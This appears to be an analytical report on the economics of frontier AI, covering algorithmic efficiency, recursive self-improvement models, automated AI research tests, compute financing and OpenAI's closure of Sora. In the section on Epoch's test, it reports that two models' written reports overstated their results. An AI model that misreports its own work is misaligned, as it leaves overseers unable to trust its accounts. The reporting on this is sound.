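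At 2 × 10²³ FLOP, which the team took as the compute frontier in 2025, the extrapolated total gain over an LSTM is a factor of 21,400. Switching to the transformer contributes a factor of 846, and the Chinchilla rule a factor of nearly 10. Together they account for 91% of the gain on a logarithmic scale, where equal multiples count equally. All other changes combined contribute a factor of about 2.5. For 2012–2023, the same method gives a gain of 6,930 times, about a third of the earlier estimate.

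If this is right, groups with small budgets gain much less from research than groups with large ones. Anyone can read about the transformer for free, but by the formula above, it gives a group with only 10¹⁸ FLOP a gain of about 115 times, and a company with 2 × 10²³ FLOP a gain about 170 times larger than that. The small group gets the full benefit of the other improvements, but they are small by comparison.

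The effects of better algorithms and more money also become hard to separate. Suppose a developer trains the same transformer design every year with a growing budget and invents nothing. Its efficiency rises by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, because the transformer's advantage grows with each larger run, but doesn't rise at all relative to an ordinary transformer. A study that used the LSTM as its baseline would show rapid algorithmic progress, and this apparent progress would stop as soon as the budget stopped growing.

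Josephson (2025), working with a separate team at the University of Chicago, reached a similar conclusion in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*. On a version of GPT-2 with about 165 million parameters, three improvements that work at any scale together gave a 3.5-fold gain. Using published results, the team estimated that the transformer gives a 10- to 50-fold gain at large scale. Josephson suggests that scale-dependent changes account for perhaps 99% of the historical gain, but the team classified methods largely from the literature and did not test each one at several scales.

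The main weakness of Gundlach and colleagues' result is its extrapolation. Their LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so their estimate for the frontier extends the curve by a factor of about a million. Researchers also spent years learning how to scale transformers well, and similar work on LSTMs might have narrowed the gap between the two. The compute figure they use for the frontier is also low, because it follows the trend for notable models in general, and the largest runs of 2025 used far more.

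Better data is a competing explanation, which Gundlach and colleagues did not test experimentally. Ho argues that much of the measured progress comes from filtering training text, improving its mix and generating new text with other models. Better data could explain why capabilities rose during 2025 even though, by Ho's account, training compute grew little that year. Data improvements may depend less on scale than new designs do, but they still cost money. Surge AI, a training-data supplier, had revenue of more than $1 billion by August 2025.

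### DeepSeek's cheap training run

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a model that performed about as well as Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, which was five months older. In Josephson's comparison of the final training runs, DeepSeek used 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800, a chip made to comply with American export controls, while Meta used 30.84 million on the more powerful H100. DeepSeek therefore needed about one eleventh of the chip time.

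This was a bigger saving than the average trend would predict. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, five months of progress cuts the compute needed by a factor of 1.6. If it grows tenfold, the factor is 2.6. Part of the difference comes from the choice of comparison, because Meta had kept to a conventional design that uses every parameter for every token. V3 has more parameters (671 billion against 405 billion), but it is a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only a small part of the model.

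DeepSeek also compressed the model's memory of earlier text, found a better way to share work among the experts and did much of the arithmetic at lower precision. According to Josephson, the most effective of these methods work best at scale. In an early 2025 essay, Epoch AI likewise expected the compressed memory and the changes to the experts to improve even the largest models. If so, a company with ten times DeepSeek's budget could gain at least as much from these methods as DeepSeek did. V3 shows that a developer with limited hardware can catch up, but its training run was still far beyond the means of a university group.

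DeepSeek published a training cost of about $5.6 million for V3, pricing each chip-hour at $2. That figure covers only the official training and leaves out earlier research and trial runs on designs, methods and data, as well as staff pay and the cost of buying the chips.

The trial runs may have cost more than the final one. Epoch AI estimates that only about 10% of OpenAI's 2024 research and development compute went into final training runs, and later work found similar proportions at Chinese companies. If DeepSeek's share was also about 10%, compute for the whole effort would have cost around $56 million at the same hourly price. The company that develops new methods has to pay for this experimentation, though rivals can avoid some of the cost by copying the methods once they are published.

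### Whether efficiency lowers spending

Better algorithms let AI companies do the same work with fewer chips. Many commentators therefore expected the companies to buy fewer after DeepSeek's release, but whether they do depends on how much more customers want when the price falls. If halving the cost of a capability leads people to use three times as much of it, total spending rises by half. If they use only one and a half times as much, spending falls by a quarter.

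Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, responded to the commentators with the Jevons paradox, the observation that more efficient use of a resource can increase total consumption of it. In an essay, Epoch AI agreed that spending would rise but rejected the analogy as proof. Most studies of today's energy markets find that efficiency reduces total use. In computing, US spending on computers grew as they became cheaper, from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1% of national output in 2000. The share then fell, although computers kept getting cheaper, perhaps because most people already had what they needed.

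The essay gives two reasons to expect AI spending to rise. First, better methods make a large training run a better investment because the developer can expect a more capable model from it. Second, cheaper AI can replace other things that firms pay for, especially labour. Pay accounts for about 60% of US national output and computing hardware for about 0.6%, so spending on AI could grow enormously if models could do most jobs. If models stopped improving at the level of a good chatbot, demand would eventually be met, and greater efficiency would then reduce spending.

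The first reason is stronger for some methods than for others. If capability rises with the logarithm of compute, a method that triples efficiency at every scale adds the same number of points to a small run and a large one, so moving from the small run to the large one adds no more capability than it did before. A scale-dependent method adds more to the large run, so the extra money buys more capability. With the exponent of 0.42 from the LSTM comparison, each tenfold increase in a transformer's compute is equivalent to a 26-fold increase in an LSTM's. Distillation has the opposite effect, because it mainly gives more developers access to capabilities that already exist.

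In the decade before the essay, spending on AI compute grew more than a thousandfold while efficiency also rose quickly, and spending has continued to climb. Efficiency gains therefore don't always reduce spending. This doesn't show that they caused the increase, since investors who expected a large market for AI might have spent as much or more without them. Josephson quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who describes a direct link in which companies put what they save through efficiency into training smarter models, limited only by their finances.

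### Whether finding better methods takes compute

Even if better methods could replace money in training, companies might need a lot of money to discover them. Some methods work well in small experiments but fail in large ones, so researchers have to test promising ideas at large scale. If AI systems take over the research, they will also need compute to run.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, modelled what happens when AI helps to build better AI. Researchers and AI systems improve algorithms, better algorithms produce more capable AI, and more capable AI speeds up the next round of research. The paper asks when this loop would make progress speed up by itself, with no growth in staff or compute. In the basic model, the condition is

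s + r × q > 1

The quantities s, r and q are each the percentage change that results from a 1% increase in something else. When algorithms are 1% more efficient, the efficiency that researchers add each year changes by s%, leaving aside any help from AI. In most industries s is well below 1, because each advance makes the next one harder. A 1% rise in AI capability speeds up research by r%, and a 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency increases AI capability by q%.

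Suppose s is 0.4, r is 0.5 and q is 0.8. Then s + rq is 0.8, so progress slows unless someone adds staff or compute. If AI became twice as useful for research, r would rise to 1 and the sum to 1.2, so progress would accelerate.

A shortage of compute can lower r. A laboratory with ten times as many good ideas but the same number of chips for testing them will not improve its algorithms ten times as fast. The fuller versions of the model therefore include compute for experiments and for running AI researchers. They also include a feedback loop in which more capable AI earns more revenue, which pays for more compute and data.

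Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated how close the industry is to the threshold at which progress sustains itself. Assuming that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both triple each year, progress would sustain itself if each additional ECI point raised research effort by at least 15%. Engineers at Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude had made them four times as productive, which Cunningham's team considers too high. Even this figure comes to only 9% per point when spread over the 16 points Claude had gained since early 2025.

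This result depends heavily on the disputed numbers for efficiency. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, as Ho guesses, while research inputs still triple, the threshold falls to about 7% and the loop would already sustain itself. The calculation implies that ten times the compute adds about 15 ECI points. If it instead adds nine points, as measured within the Llama families, the threshold rises to about 26%. Naam is more sceptical, and estimates in *Can AI self-improvement overcome diminishing returns?* that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself.

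Scale dependence creates a further difficulty, which the paper discusses in an appendix. In an extreme case, better algorithms stop raising capability once there is too little compute to make use of them. Automated researchers could then produce excellent designs that nobody could afford to train. But researchers may have found so many methods that suit large runs because their budgets were growing. If compute stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for methods that work well on small runs, though there is little historical evidence of how many exist.

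Some evidence suggests that automated research soon runs into diminishing returns. In a METR experiment from July 2026, agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. They found cheap improvements at first, but their progress almost stopped once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. Human contributors cost about $2,500 for each 1% of speed-up, and their returns fell much more slowly.

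### Epoch's test of automated research

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) reports a direct test of whether models can invent a better training method. Owen and Bye chose Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent technique from human researchers in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. They then asked models that had never seen the paper on this technique to find a method that improved performance as much as it did.

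The models ran experiments on thousands of dollars' worth of chip time. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' written reports overstated their results. Two newer models did better but fell short of the human method. Their training data already included the technique, so their scores are weaker evidence that they could have invented it.

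One technique is a small sample, and a frontier laboratory would spend far more on an important idea. But a larger budget may not have been enough. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) describes an experiment in which a Princeton-led team gave agents the research questions from two unpublished papers, thousands of dollars and six days. The papers' authors rejected both attempts. The agents dropped promising directions after testing them on poor data and finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent, so poor judgement seems to have limited them more than a lack of money.

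### Algorithms first or money first

The best recent evidence for putting algorithms first comes from inside Anthropic. METR examined the company's internal data for 11 weeks and concluded that, as of October 2026, Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR found additional compute did not account for the change, and attributed about 80% of it to the company's use of its own AI in research. This is compatible with the failures in Epoch's test, because people at Anthropic still direct the work and AI helps with the parts it does well.

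On this view, AI could speed up the work on data, training tasks and small design changes, which doesn't have to wait for a larger training run. METR reported no bottleneck so far that would stop further acceleration. But Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version. Outsiders therefore cannot check METR's finding, which is the most important point here.

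Those who think money matters most can answer that this kind of research is expensive. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) puts the median researcher's use of AI agents in October at $2,400 a day at list prices. That would be $600,000 over a year of 250 working days. The top tenth of researchers by usage each used at least $23,000 worth a day. OpenAI's own costs are lower than its list prices, but a small laboratory working the same way would have to pay close to list price. The case for money also has the longer record behind it. The largest known gain in efficiency, from the transformer, seems to have needed growing budgets to have its full effect.

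Agents can replace some of the compute and staff that research needs. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their agents for three months, and the median answer was 30% of their team's compute or, to a separate question, 40% of its staff. These are opinions about small changes, and they do not show how far a laboratory could get if its compute stopped growing.

Company records cannot show how well staff can substitute for compute in AI research while all the inputs to research are growing at once. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026, after agent use and compute supply had both increased. An earlier attempt to estimate substitutability from prices and wages was inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues propose that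 laboratories give their research teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and compute and compare the results, though they acknowledge the expense. A cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

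## Where the money comes from and what limits it

AI companies pay for research, training runs and data centres long before customers pay for the results. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that capital expenditure on AI, meaning spending on long-lived assets such as chips and buildings, was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026. This is almost 1% of world output. Much of the money comes from the profits of hyperscalers, the few companies that own very large cloud data centres. Their spending is now growing faster than their income, so shareholders and lenders are supplying more of the total.

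### Selling a share of future profits

A young AI company usually starts with venture funding, in which investors buy new shares in a private company and make money only if it becomes more valuable. Each sale leaves the earlier owners with a smaller part of the company, so the amount the company can raise depends on what buyers expect it to earn. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* lists Anthropic's private rounds up to February 2026, and Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026) reports the last private round, in May. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November.

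| Date | New money | Value of the company | Part sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | $3.5 billion | $61.5 billion | 5.7% |
| September 2025 | $13 billion | $183 billion | 7.1% |
| February 2026 | $30 billion | $380 billion | 7.9% |
| May 2026 | $65 billion | $965 billion | 6.7% |
| November 2026 | $105 billion | about $1.5 trillion | about 7% |

The last sale raised 30 times as much as the first for a similar part of the company.

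Anthropic's November share sale was the largest stock-market debut on record. Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026) explains that seven technology companies bought $26 billion of the shares, with Google and Nvidia buying $10 billion each. Both also sell to Anthropic, so some of their money will return to them as payment for chips and cloud services. Google's purchase also counts towards an earlier promise to invest. The $26 billion is therefore weaker evidence of confidence in Anthropic than the money from buyers that don't sell to it.

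### What customers pay

AI companies often report revenue as a run rate, which is recent revenue extrapolated to a full year. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at $6.5 billion at the start of 2025, $30 billion a year later and $105 billion by August 2026. These totals mix two accounting methods, because when a customer buys through a cloud platform, Anthropic counts the whole payment and OpenAI counts only its own share.

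Anthropic's revenue growth has slowed since the spring. Its revenue run rate more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026. The run rate reportedly rose from $65 billion at the end of July to $81 billion at the end of October, a pace that would multiply it by about 2.4 in a year.

Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) reports revenue of $16.96 billion and an operating loss of $567 million for that quarter. Revenue was about $1.70 per dollar spent on compute, down from $2.08 in the second quarter.

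Customers therefore pay for the compute that Anthropic already uses, but the company has ordered far more. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) gives the payment schedule from the company's share prospectus. Of the $900.9 billion, mostly for computing, $70.7 billion is due in the year starting October 2026 and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. The November share sale would cover about a year and a half of payments at the first year's rate.

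### Hyperscalers are running short of cash

Hyperscalers' capital expenditure was $241 billion in 2024 and $416 billion in 2025. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* puts the figure at $777 billion for 2026 and about $1.1 trillion for 2027. These totals include some non-AI spending because the companies don't consistently report AI spending separately.

For years the companies could pay for all this from operating cash flow, the cash their businesses bring in before investment. Epoch AI fitted trends to the accounts of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle from 2023 to early 2026. Capital expenditure grew by about 70% a year and operating cash flow by about 23%. On these trends, the five companies' combined capital expenditure overtakes their operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Oracle's trends had already crossed by June, while Microsoft's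 would not cross until 2028. The combined date shifts by a quarter or so depending on where the trends start and how seasonal sales are treated.

Amazon's results fit the trend. Amazon (2026) reported that its operating cash flow rose by 29% to $168.3 billion in the year to September 2026, but its capital expenditure exceeded that by $42.4 billion. The company still made a profit because accounting rules spread the cost of equipment over its useful life. A company can therefore report healthy profits for some time while spending more cash than it brings in. For example, a company that buys $50 billion of chips and expects them to last five years pays $50 billion at once but records a cost of $10 billion a year.

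The companies have filled the gap by borrowing and selling shares. The five of them issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). Alphabet raised $85 billion by selling shares, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*. The LaC News24 article also reports a Bank of America forecast that hyperscalers will be about $163 billion short of cash in 2027.

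Existing shareholders can obstruct a company's plans to raise money by selling new shares. Meta planned to raise $95 billion, about $60 billion of it from a new class of non-voting shares (Hoffman, *Meta announces $95B offering to fund AI*, 2026). Shareholders sued over the new class, and Meta agreed not to issue it before the end of a trial that begins in April 2027 (CNA, *Meta pauses Class C share issuance amid shareholder lawsuit*, 2026).

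### How Anthropic got its chips on credit

In November 2025 Anthropic announced a plan to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure, although its revenue was then running at less than $9 billion a year. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of loans behind the plan. The larger part, $34.5 billion, pays for more than a gigawatt of TPUs, Google's AI chips, which Broadcom supplies. (Builders measure data centres by the electrical power they can deliver to the chips.) The deal works like this:

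1. Anthropic commits to leasing the chips for five years.
2. AI XPV Platform, a separate company that exists only for this deal, borrows from banks and investment funds on the strength of the lease.
3. The separate company buys the chips and owns them. Lenders release the money in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives.
4. Anthropic pays rent, which the company uses to pay interest and repay the loans.
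5. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the chips. It then covers what is still missing on $30 billion of the debt, up to a reported maximum of $29 billion.

Broadcom earns money on the chips, so it offers the guarantee, though it lends nothing at the start. Lenders trust Broadcom because it has a longer record and more varied income than Anthropic.

The guaranteed debt consists of $6 billion at one percentage point above the US government's borrowing rate and $24 billion at 5.75%. The remaining $4.5 billion has no guarantee, and its lenders get their money back only after the others, so they charge 8.5%. On $24 billion, the difference between 5.75% and 8.5% is $660 million a year. The guarantee alone probably saves less than that, because the lenders of the $24 billion also have an earlier claim on the chips.

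If Anthropic defaulted with the full $34.5 billion outstanding and the chips sold for $20 billion, the guaranteed lenders would take all $20 billion and Broadcom would pay them another $10 billion. The remaining lenders would recover nothing.

If five equal yearly payments repaid the whole debt at an average interest rate of 6%, the rent would be about $8.2 billion a year. That is nearly as much as Anthropic's customers were paying a year when it announced the plan, and about a tenth of its revenue run rate in October 2026. The lenders were relying on future revenue, and Anthropic needed the chips their money bought to earn it.

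The buildings have similar financing. Developers at five sites borrowed about $15.2 billion to construct data centres for Fluidstack, a cloud company that supplies them to Anthropic. The developers will repay the loans with Fluidstack's rent, and Google has promised to cover part of the losses if Fluidstack stops paying. Even with that guarantee, the developer at one site, Lake Mariner in New York, pays 7.75% interest on $3.2 billion. Epoch AI attributes the high rate to the risk of construction delays and to the limits of Google's guarantee.

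### Waiting for buildings, power and memory

Money becomes compute only after a delay, and larger projects take longer. Epoch AI estimated these lead times in 2025:

| Main constraint | Developer's investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
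| Building a very large data centre or a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

By this estimate, each tenfold increase in investment adds about a year to lead times, though individual projects vary widely. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, while Meta's Hyperion was to take four to five years. Longer lead times have not yet slowed the largest buyers. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple its 2025 spending and faster growth than the 2.2 times a year from which the lead-time estimate started.

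Developers cope with the delay by ordering early, so they depend heavily on their demand forecasts. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware. A company that expects demand to triple every year will order enough to have 5.2 times its present compute in 18 months. If demand only doubles every year, the company will need 2.8 times its present compute, and nearly half of what it has will be unused. If demand grows faster than expected, the company has to turn customers away, which is closer to Anthropic's position so far.

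Power is one reason for the long waits. A site with permits and a large grid connection is much scarcer than empty land, and large American power plants have historically taken two to six years to build. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the federal energy regulator ordered all six regional grid operators under its authority to justify or reform their rules for connecting data centres. Anthropic and Fluidstack work with several developers partly because each developer already controls sites with power.

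Memory is another bottleneck. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips beside the processor that feed it data quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* identifies this memory and the advanced packaging that joins it to the processor as the limits on AI chip production in 2025. Memory now makes up 63% of the cost of a chip's components, up from 52% in early 2024. Three companies make most of the world's memory, and the investment bank Jefferies expects them to benefit from strong pricing power, according to NewKerala's *AI Capex Boom Strains Hyperscalers' Cash Flow, DRAM Makers Gain Power* (2026).

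While supply is fixed, extra spending mostly raises prices. The hourly price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30% in early 2026, so a billion dollars bought about 23% less compute. Supply does eventually respond. According to Epoch AI, the total computing power of the TPUs Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

### How much compute the leaders can still take over

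A developer can also grow by renting compute that someone else was using. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of a second data centre from xAI, for up to $15 billion a year. This gave it the equivalent of at least 300,000 Nvidia H100 chips without waiting for construction.

At the end of 2025, the leading AI developers could still take over a lot of compute from other uses. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute, and that the five best-equipped developers (these two, xAI and the frontier teams at Google and Meta) probably used less than half. The rest ran work such as advertising and recommendation systems, image generators and smaller language models. The estimates are rough, especially for Google and Meta, which don't publish how they divide their chips.

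OpenAI's compute has been growing about fourfold a year and the world's about threefold. If OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the total and keep to those rates, their share grows by a third every year:

share after t years = 20% × (4/3)^t

The share passes 40% after about two and a half years and 80% within five, and would reach 100% after about five and a half. These dates depend heavily on how fast the world total grows. If the total only doubled each year, the low end of the range Epoch AI considers plausible, the share would reach 100% in 2.3 years. In practice the limit would come earlier, because other developers are competing for the same chips.

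Once the leaders' share of the world's compute stops rising, their compute can grow only as fast as the total. To keep it growing fourfold a year, the industry would have to multiply its spending by about 2.7 each year, assuming that a dollar keeps buying 1.49 times as much compute as it did the year before. Spending would rise from $1 trillion in 2027 to about $7 trillion in 2029, more than 6% of current world output. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically. The forecasts that Vanguard collected instead show hyperscaler spending staying nearly flat, at $1.1–1.2 trillion a year from 2027 to 2030.

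### Why investors do not spend $25 trillion

Some economic models imply that the world is investing far too little in AI. In GATE, a model of how AI could automate work, the optimal investment in AI today is $25 trillion, about 25 times actual yearly spending. That figure is more plausible if AI will eventually do most paid work.

Epoch AI considers the result dubious, because nobody knows what the returns will be. The second phase of xAI's Colossus needed nearly $10 billion of hardware. Making it a thousand times larger would cost at least $10 trillion, and investors could lose most of that if they turned out to be wrong. If they paid for a tenfold expansion first, they would risk $100 billion and could stop if the results were poor. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tried to raise $7 trillion for chips and data centres in early 2024, investors and chip makers reacted with disbelief.

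Lead times make the cautious approach slower, because investors can't see what each expansion earns until it opens. GATE does not model these delays in much detail. Epoch AI acknowledges that investors could move faster if they could predict returns before a system is in use, or if a government paid for a crash programme.

Investors have also been willing to revise their plans before the last expansion is complete. Analysts' forecasts of 2026 spending by the five hyperscalers rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July, according to Khaleej Times' *AI investment boom puts Big Tech's free cash flow under pressure* (2026). Rapid revenue growth probably helped persuade investors.

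### Whether finance will run out first

Epoch AI concluded from Anthropic's loans that financing was unlikely to be the first thing to limit the leading developers' compute. Lenders had provided $4.5 billion, without a guarantee, to support a company with a short record. Broadcom and the lenders also described the chip deal as the first in a series covering more than 20 gigawatts by 2028. At the first deal's price, that would require up to about $700 billion. The November share sale further supported Epoch AI's conclusion, because Anthropic sold 19% more shares than planned, at a price above its original range.

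But one company's success in a year of extraordinary growth is limited evidence. Broadcom's guarantee covered 87% of the chip loans. If Broadcom guaranteed 20 gigawatts on the same terms, its maximum exposure could approach $600 billion before repayments. If AI demand collapsed, Broadcom would have to pay out while its own sales were falling. Chips and power were scarcer than loans for Anthropic in 2026, but finance may already be the tighter limit for Oracle, whose capital expenditure was 174% of its operating cash flow in its last financial year.

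Those who expect an investment bust point to the mismatch between what AI companies owe and what their customers have promised. Kahn (2026) notes in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from business customers who pay for what they use, and that many can cut their use or leave with little notice. In June 2026 Anthropic had only about $10.8 billion of future revenue under contract, but it must pay for much of its compute even if that compute goes unused. Competition could also push prices down. In a survey by the consultancy Capgemini, 59% of executives at large companies planned to use more open-weight models, which anyone with the hardware can run.

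One argument against a bust is that customers are using new capacity quickly. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said they were taking it almost as fast as the company installed it (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). Sales at Amazon's cloud business rose by 39% in a year. But its customers include Anthropic and OpenAI, so part of the demand depends on their ability to keep raising money. You and Bye's argument depends less on that fundraising. They expect revenue to keep growing for a while even if models stop improving, as more firms adopt the existing ones.

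Anthropic's commitments up to the end of 2030 average about $106 billion a year. If compute takes 59% of revenue, as it did in the third quarter of 2026, the company needs average revenue of roughly $180 billion a year, a little over twice its October run rate. At its recent pace of growth, it would reach that level within a year. At 30% a year it would take about three years, and Anthropic would probably have to raise more money in the meantime. If revenue stopped growing, it would have to renegotiate the commitments or cut its other costs severely.

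Higher interest rates alone would probably not stop construction. If all the chip debt carried 8.5% interest, the yearly rent in the earlier example would rise by only 7%, because most of the rent repays principal. Lenders are more likely to withdraw if they begin to doubt the rent, the guarantor and the resale value of the chips at the same time.

The chips' resale value is weak protection. If chips keep 72% of their value each year, as Cottier and colleagues assumed, $34.5 billion of them would be worth about $17.9 billion after two years, when Anthropic would still owe $21.9 billion. The lenders without a guarantee could absorb most of that shortfall. But if Anthropic failed because demand for AI had fallen, many other owners would be selling chips too. At half the expected price, the shortfall would be $13 billion, and Broadcom would have to cover more than $8 billion of it.

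Investors had become more cautious by late 2026. Alphabet's shares fell by 12% in one day after its third-quarter results, and Microsoft lowered its planned capital expenditure from $175 billion to $170 billion, according to CNA's *Amazon sinks as AI spending eclipses fastest cloud growth in five years* (2026). Reuters' *Meta raises US$15 billion in five-part US bond sale* (2026) reports that Meta, a profitable company with a high credit rating, had to offer 5.85% on five-year bonds. That is slightly more than the rate that lenders with guaranteed loans accepted for Anthropic's chips earlier in the year, though interest rates in general may also have changed.

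Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its suppliers also depend on outside financing and may deliver capacity late or not at all if they lose it. Chips already running would stay in use, so a withdrawal of credit would mainly reduce the compute due to come online one to three years later.

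## How AI companies choose which capabilities to pay for

A developer that has raised enough money still has to decide how to use its chips. New data centres take a year or more to open, so its supply is nearly fixed until then. While a chip is training a video model, the company can't also use it to serve customers or test an idea for a coding agent. The company may therefore pass over a capability that would pay for itself because another would earn more from the same chips.

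Suppose a developer has $100 million of chip time to spare. A video project would bring in $150 million and a coding project $300 million, but each would use all of the chip time. Either would make a profit, but the developer can run only one. If it chose video, it would give up the $300 million from coding, which economists call the opportunity cost of the video project. With twice as many chips at the same price, the developer would build both.

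AI companies can buy extra computing capacity at short notice, but it costs more. Anthropic secured $5 billion of capacity through short-term commitments in the third quarter of 2026, about half of its compute bill, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3*. The company said this capacity was significantly more expensive than what it buys under multi-year agreements.

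### Research, training runs and customers

Anthropic's accounts give the best recent picture of how a frontier developer divides its compute. Tom's Hardware estimated the split from the prospectus:

| Use of Anthropic's compute | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Serving paying customers (at most) | $1.02 billion (44%) | $2.38 billion (27%) |
| Free access to Claude (at most) | $0.12 billion (5%) | $0.64 billion (7%) |
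| Training, research and internal use (at least) | $1.20 billion (51%) | $5.93 billion (66%) |
| Total | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |

Anthropic put about 70% of the compute it added between the two periods into research and training, although customers wanted more than it could supply. Serving customers cost only about 15 cents per dollar of revenue, so Anthropic could probably have raised its income immediately by moving chips from research to serving customers, even if the additional customers had paid less than average. It evidently expected a better model to be worth more than that income, and many of its customers can leave at short notice if a rival's model overtakes Claude.

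Some AI companies have responded to the compute shortage by limiting customers' use. Tech Brew's *The great compute crunch* reports that Anthropic began metering use more tightly on weekdays between 8 a.m. and 2 p.m. Eastern time, and that OpenAI set new daily limits for some subscribers. Anthropic also schedules training around these peak hours, according to a source quoted in Axios' *AI's compute wars*.

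The accounts do not separate final training runs from the experiments that precede them. Epoch AI estimated that final runs took about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. If the same was true of Anthropic in early 2026, final runs took about 7% of its total compute, or roughly $600 million. This figure is rough because it applies OpenAI's proportion to a different company two years later. But it suggests that managers make many of the important choices about capabilities well before the final run, when they decide which experiments get chips.

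OpenAI's spending also leans towards research. Its audited accounts for 2024 show $7.81 billion for research and development and $2.65 billion for the cost of revenue, according to Where's Your Ed At's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025*. TechSpot reports that research and development rose to $19.18 billion in 2025, more than OpenAI's total revenue, with $10.59 billion of it going to Microsoft, one of its main suppliers of compute. Research and development includes staff pay, so these figures are not directly comparable with Anthropic's compute shares.

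### Why OpenAI closed Sora

In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would close Sora, which generated short videos from written descriptions. The company had shown the first version in February 2024 and released a separate app in September 2025. The app reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026), but by January downloads were falling steeply.

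Sora cost OpenAI about $1 million a day, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora burned a million dollars a day*. Its users peaked at about one million and soon fell to about 500,000. OpenAI was therefore spending about $30 to $60 per user per month, while a ChatGPT Plus subscription, which included some use of Sora, cost $20 a month.

Sora's earnings are harder to establish. Miraflow, an AI vendor, quotes estimates from the data firm Appfigures that the app took in about $540,000 in December 2025 and $367,000 in January 2026. The January figure is about 1% of a month's reported costs. But *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* explains that most of Sora's revenue came through paid ChatGPT plans, and outsiders cannot tell how many people subscribed for the videos. Disney had agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI and license more than 200 characters for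 use in Sora, but the deal ended before any money changed hands.

Futurism's *The Real Reason OpenAI Shut Sora Down Is a Warning* cites a Journal report that OpenAI wanted the chips for coding and business products based on its next model, code-named Spud. OpenAI also cancelled training runs for new video models. A spokesperson described the decision as "disciplined focus on where we apply that compute". City AM's *OpenAI sharpens its focus as Sora falls and funding web tightens* quotes the finance chief, Sarah Friar, on the "hard choices" about where to use capacity.

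A shortage of chips probably doesn't fully explain Sora's closure. At $1 million a day, Sora would have cost $365 million a year, less than 1% of the roughly $50 billion that OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026. The daily figure may leave out the cost of training new video models, in which case the saving would be larger. Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* points to other motives. Sora had drawn complaints about copyright and fake videos of public figures, and OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public. A week before the closure, OpenAI's head of applications, Fidji Simo, had told staff to pause "side quests" and focus on coding and business users.

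OpenAI said the Sora team would continue to work on "world simulation", in which a model learns how objects move and interact, for use in robotics. Creative Bloq's *What does OpenAI's Sora shutdown mean for the future of AI video?* adds that competitors such as Runway and Kling stood to gain from Sora's exit. Google and xAI also kept working on video, according to The Information's *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora*.

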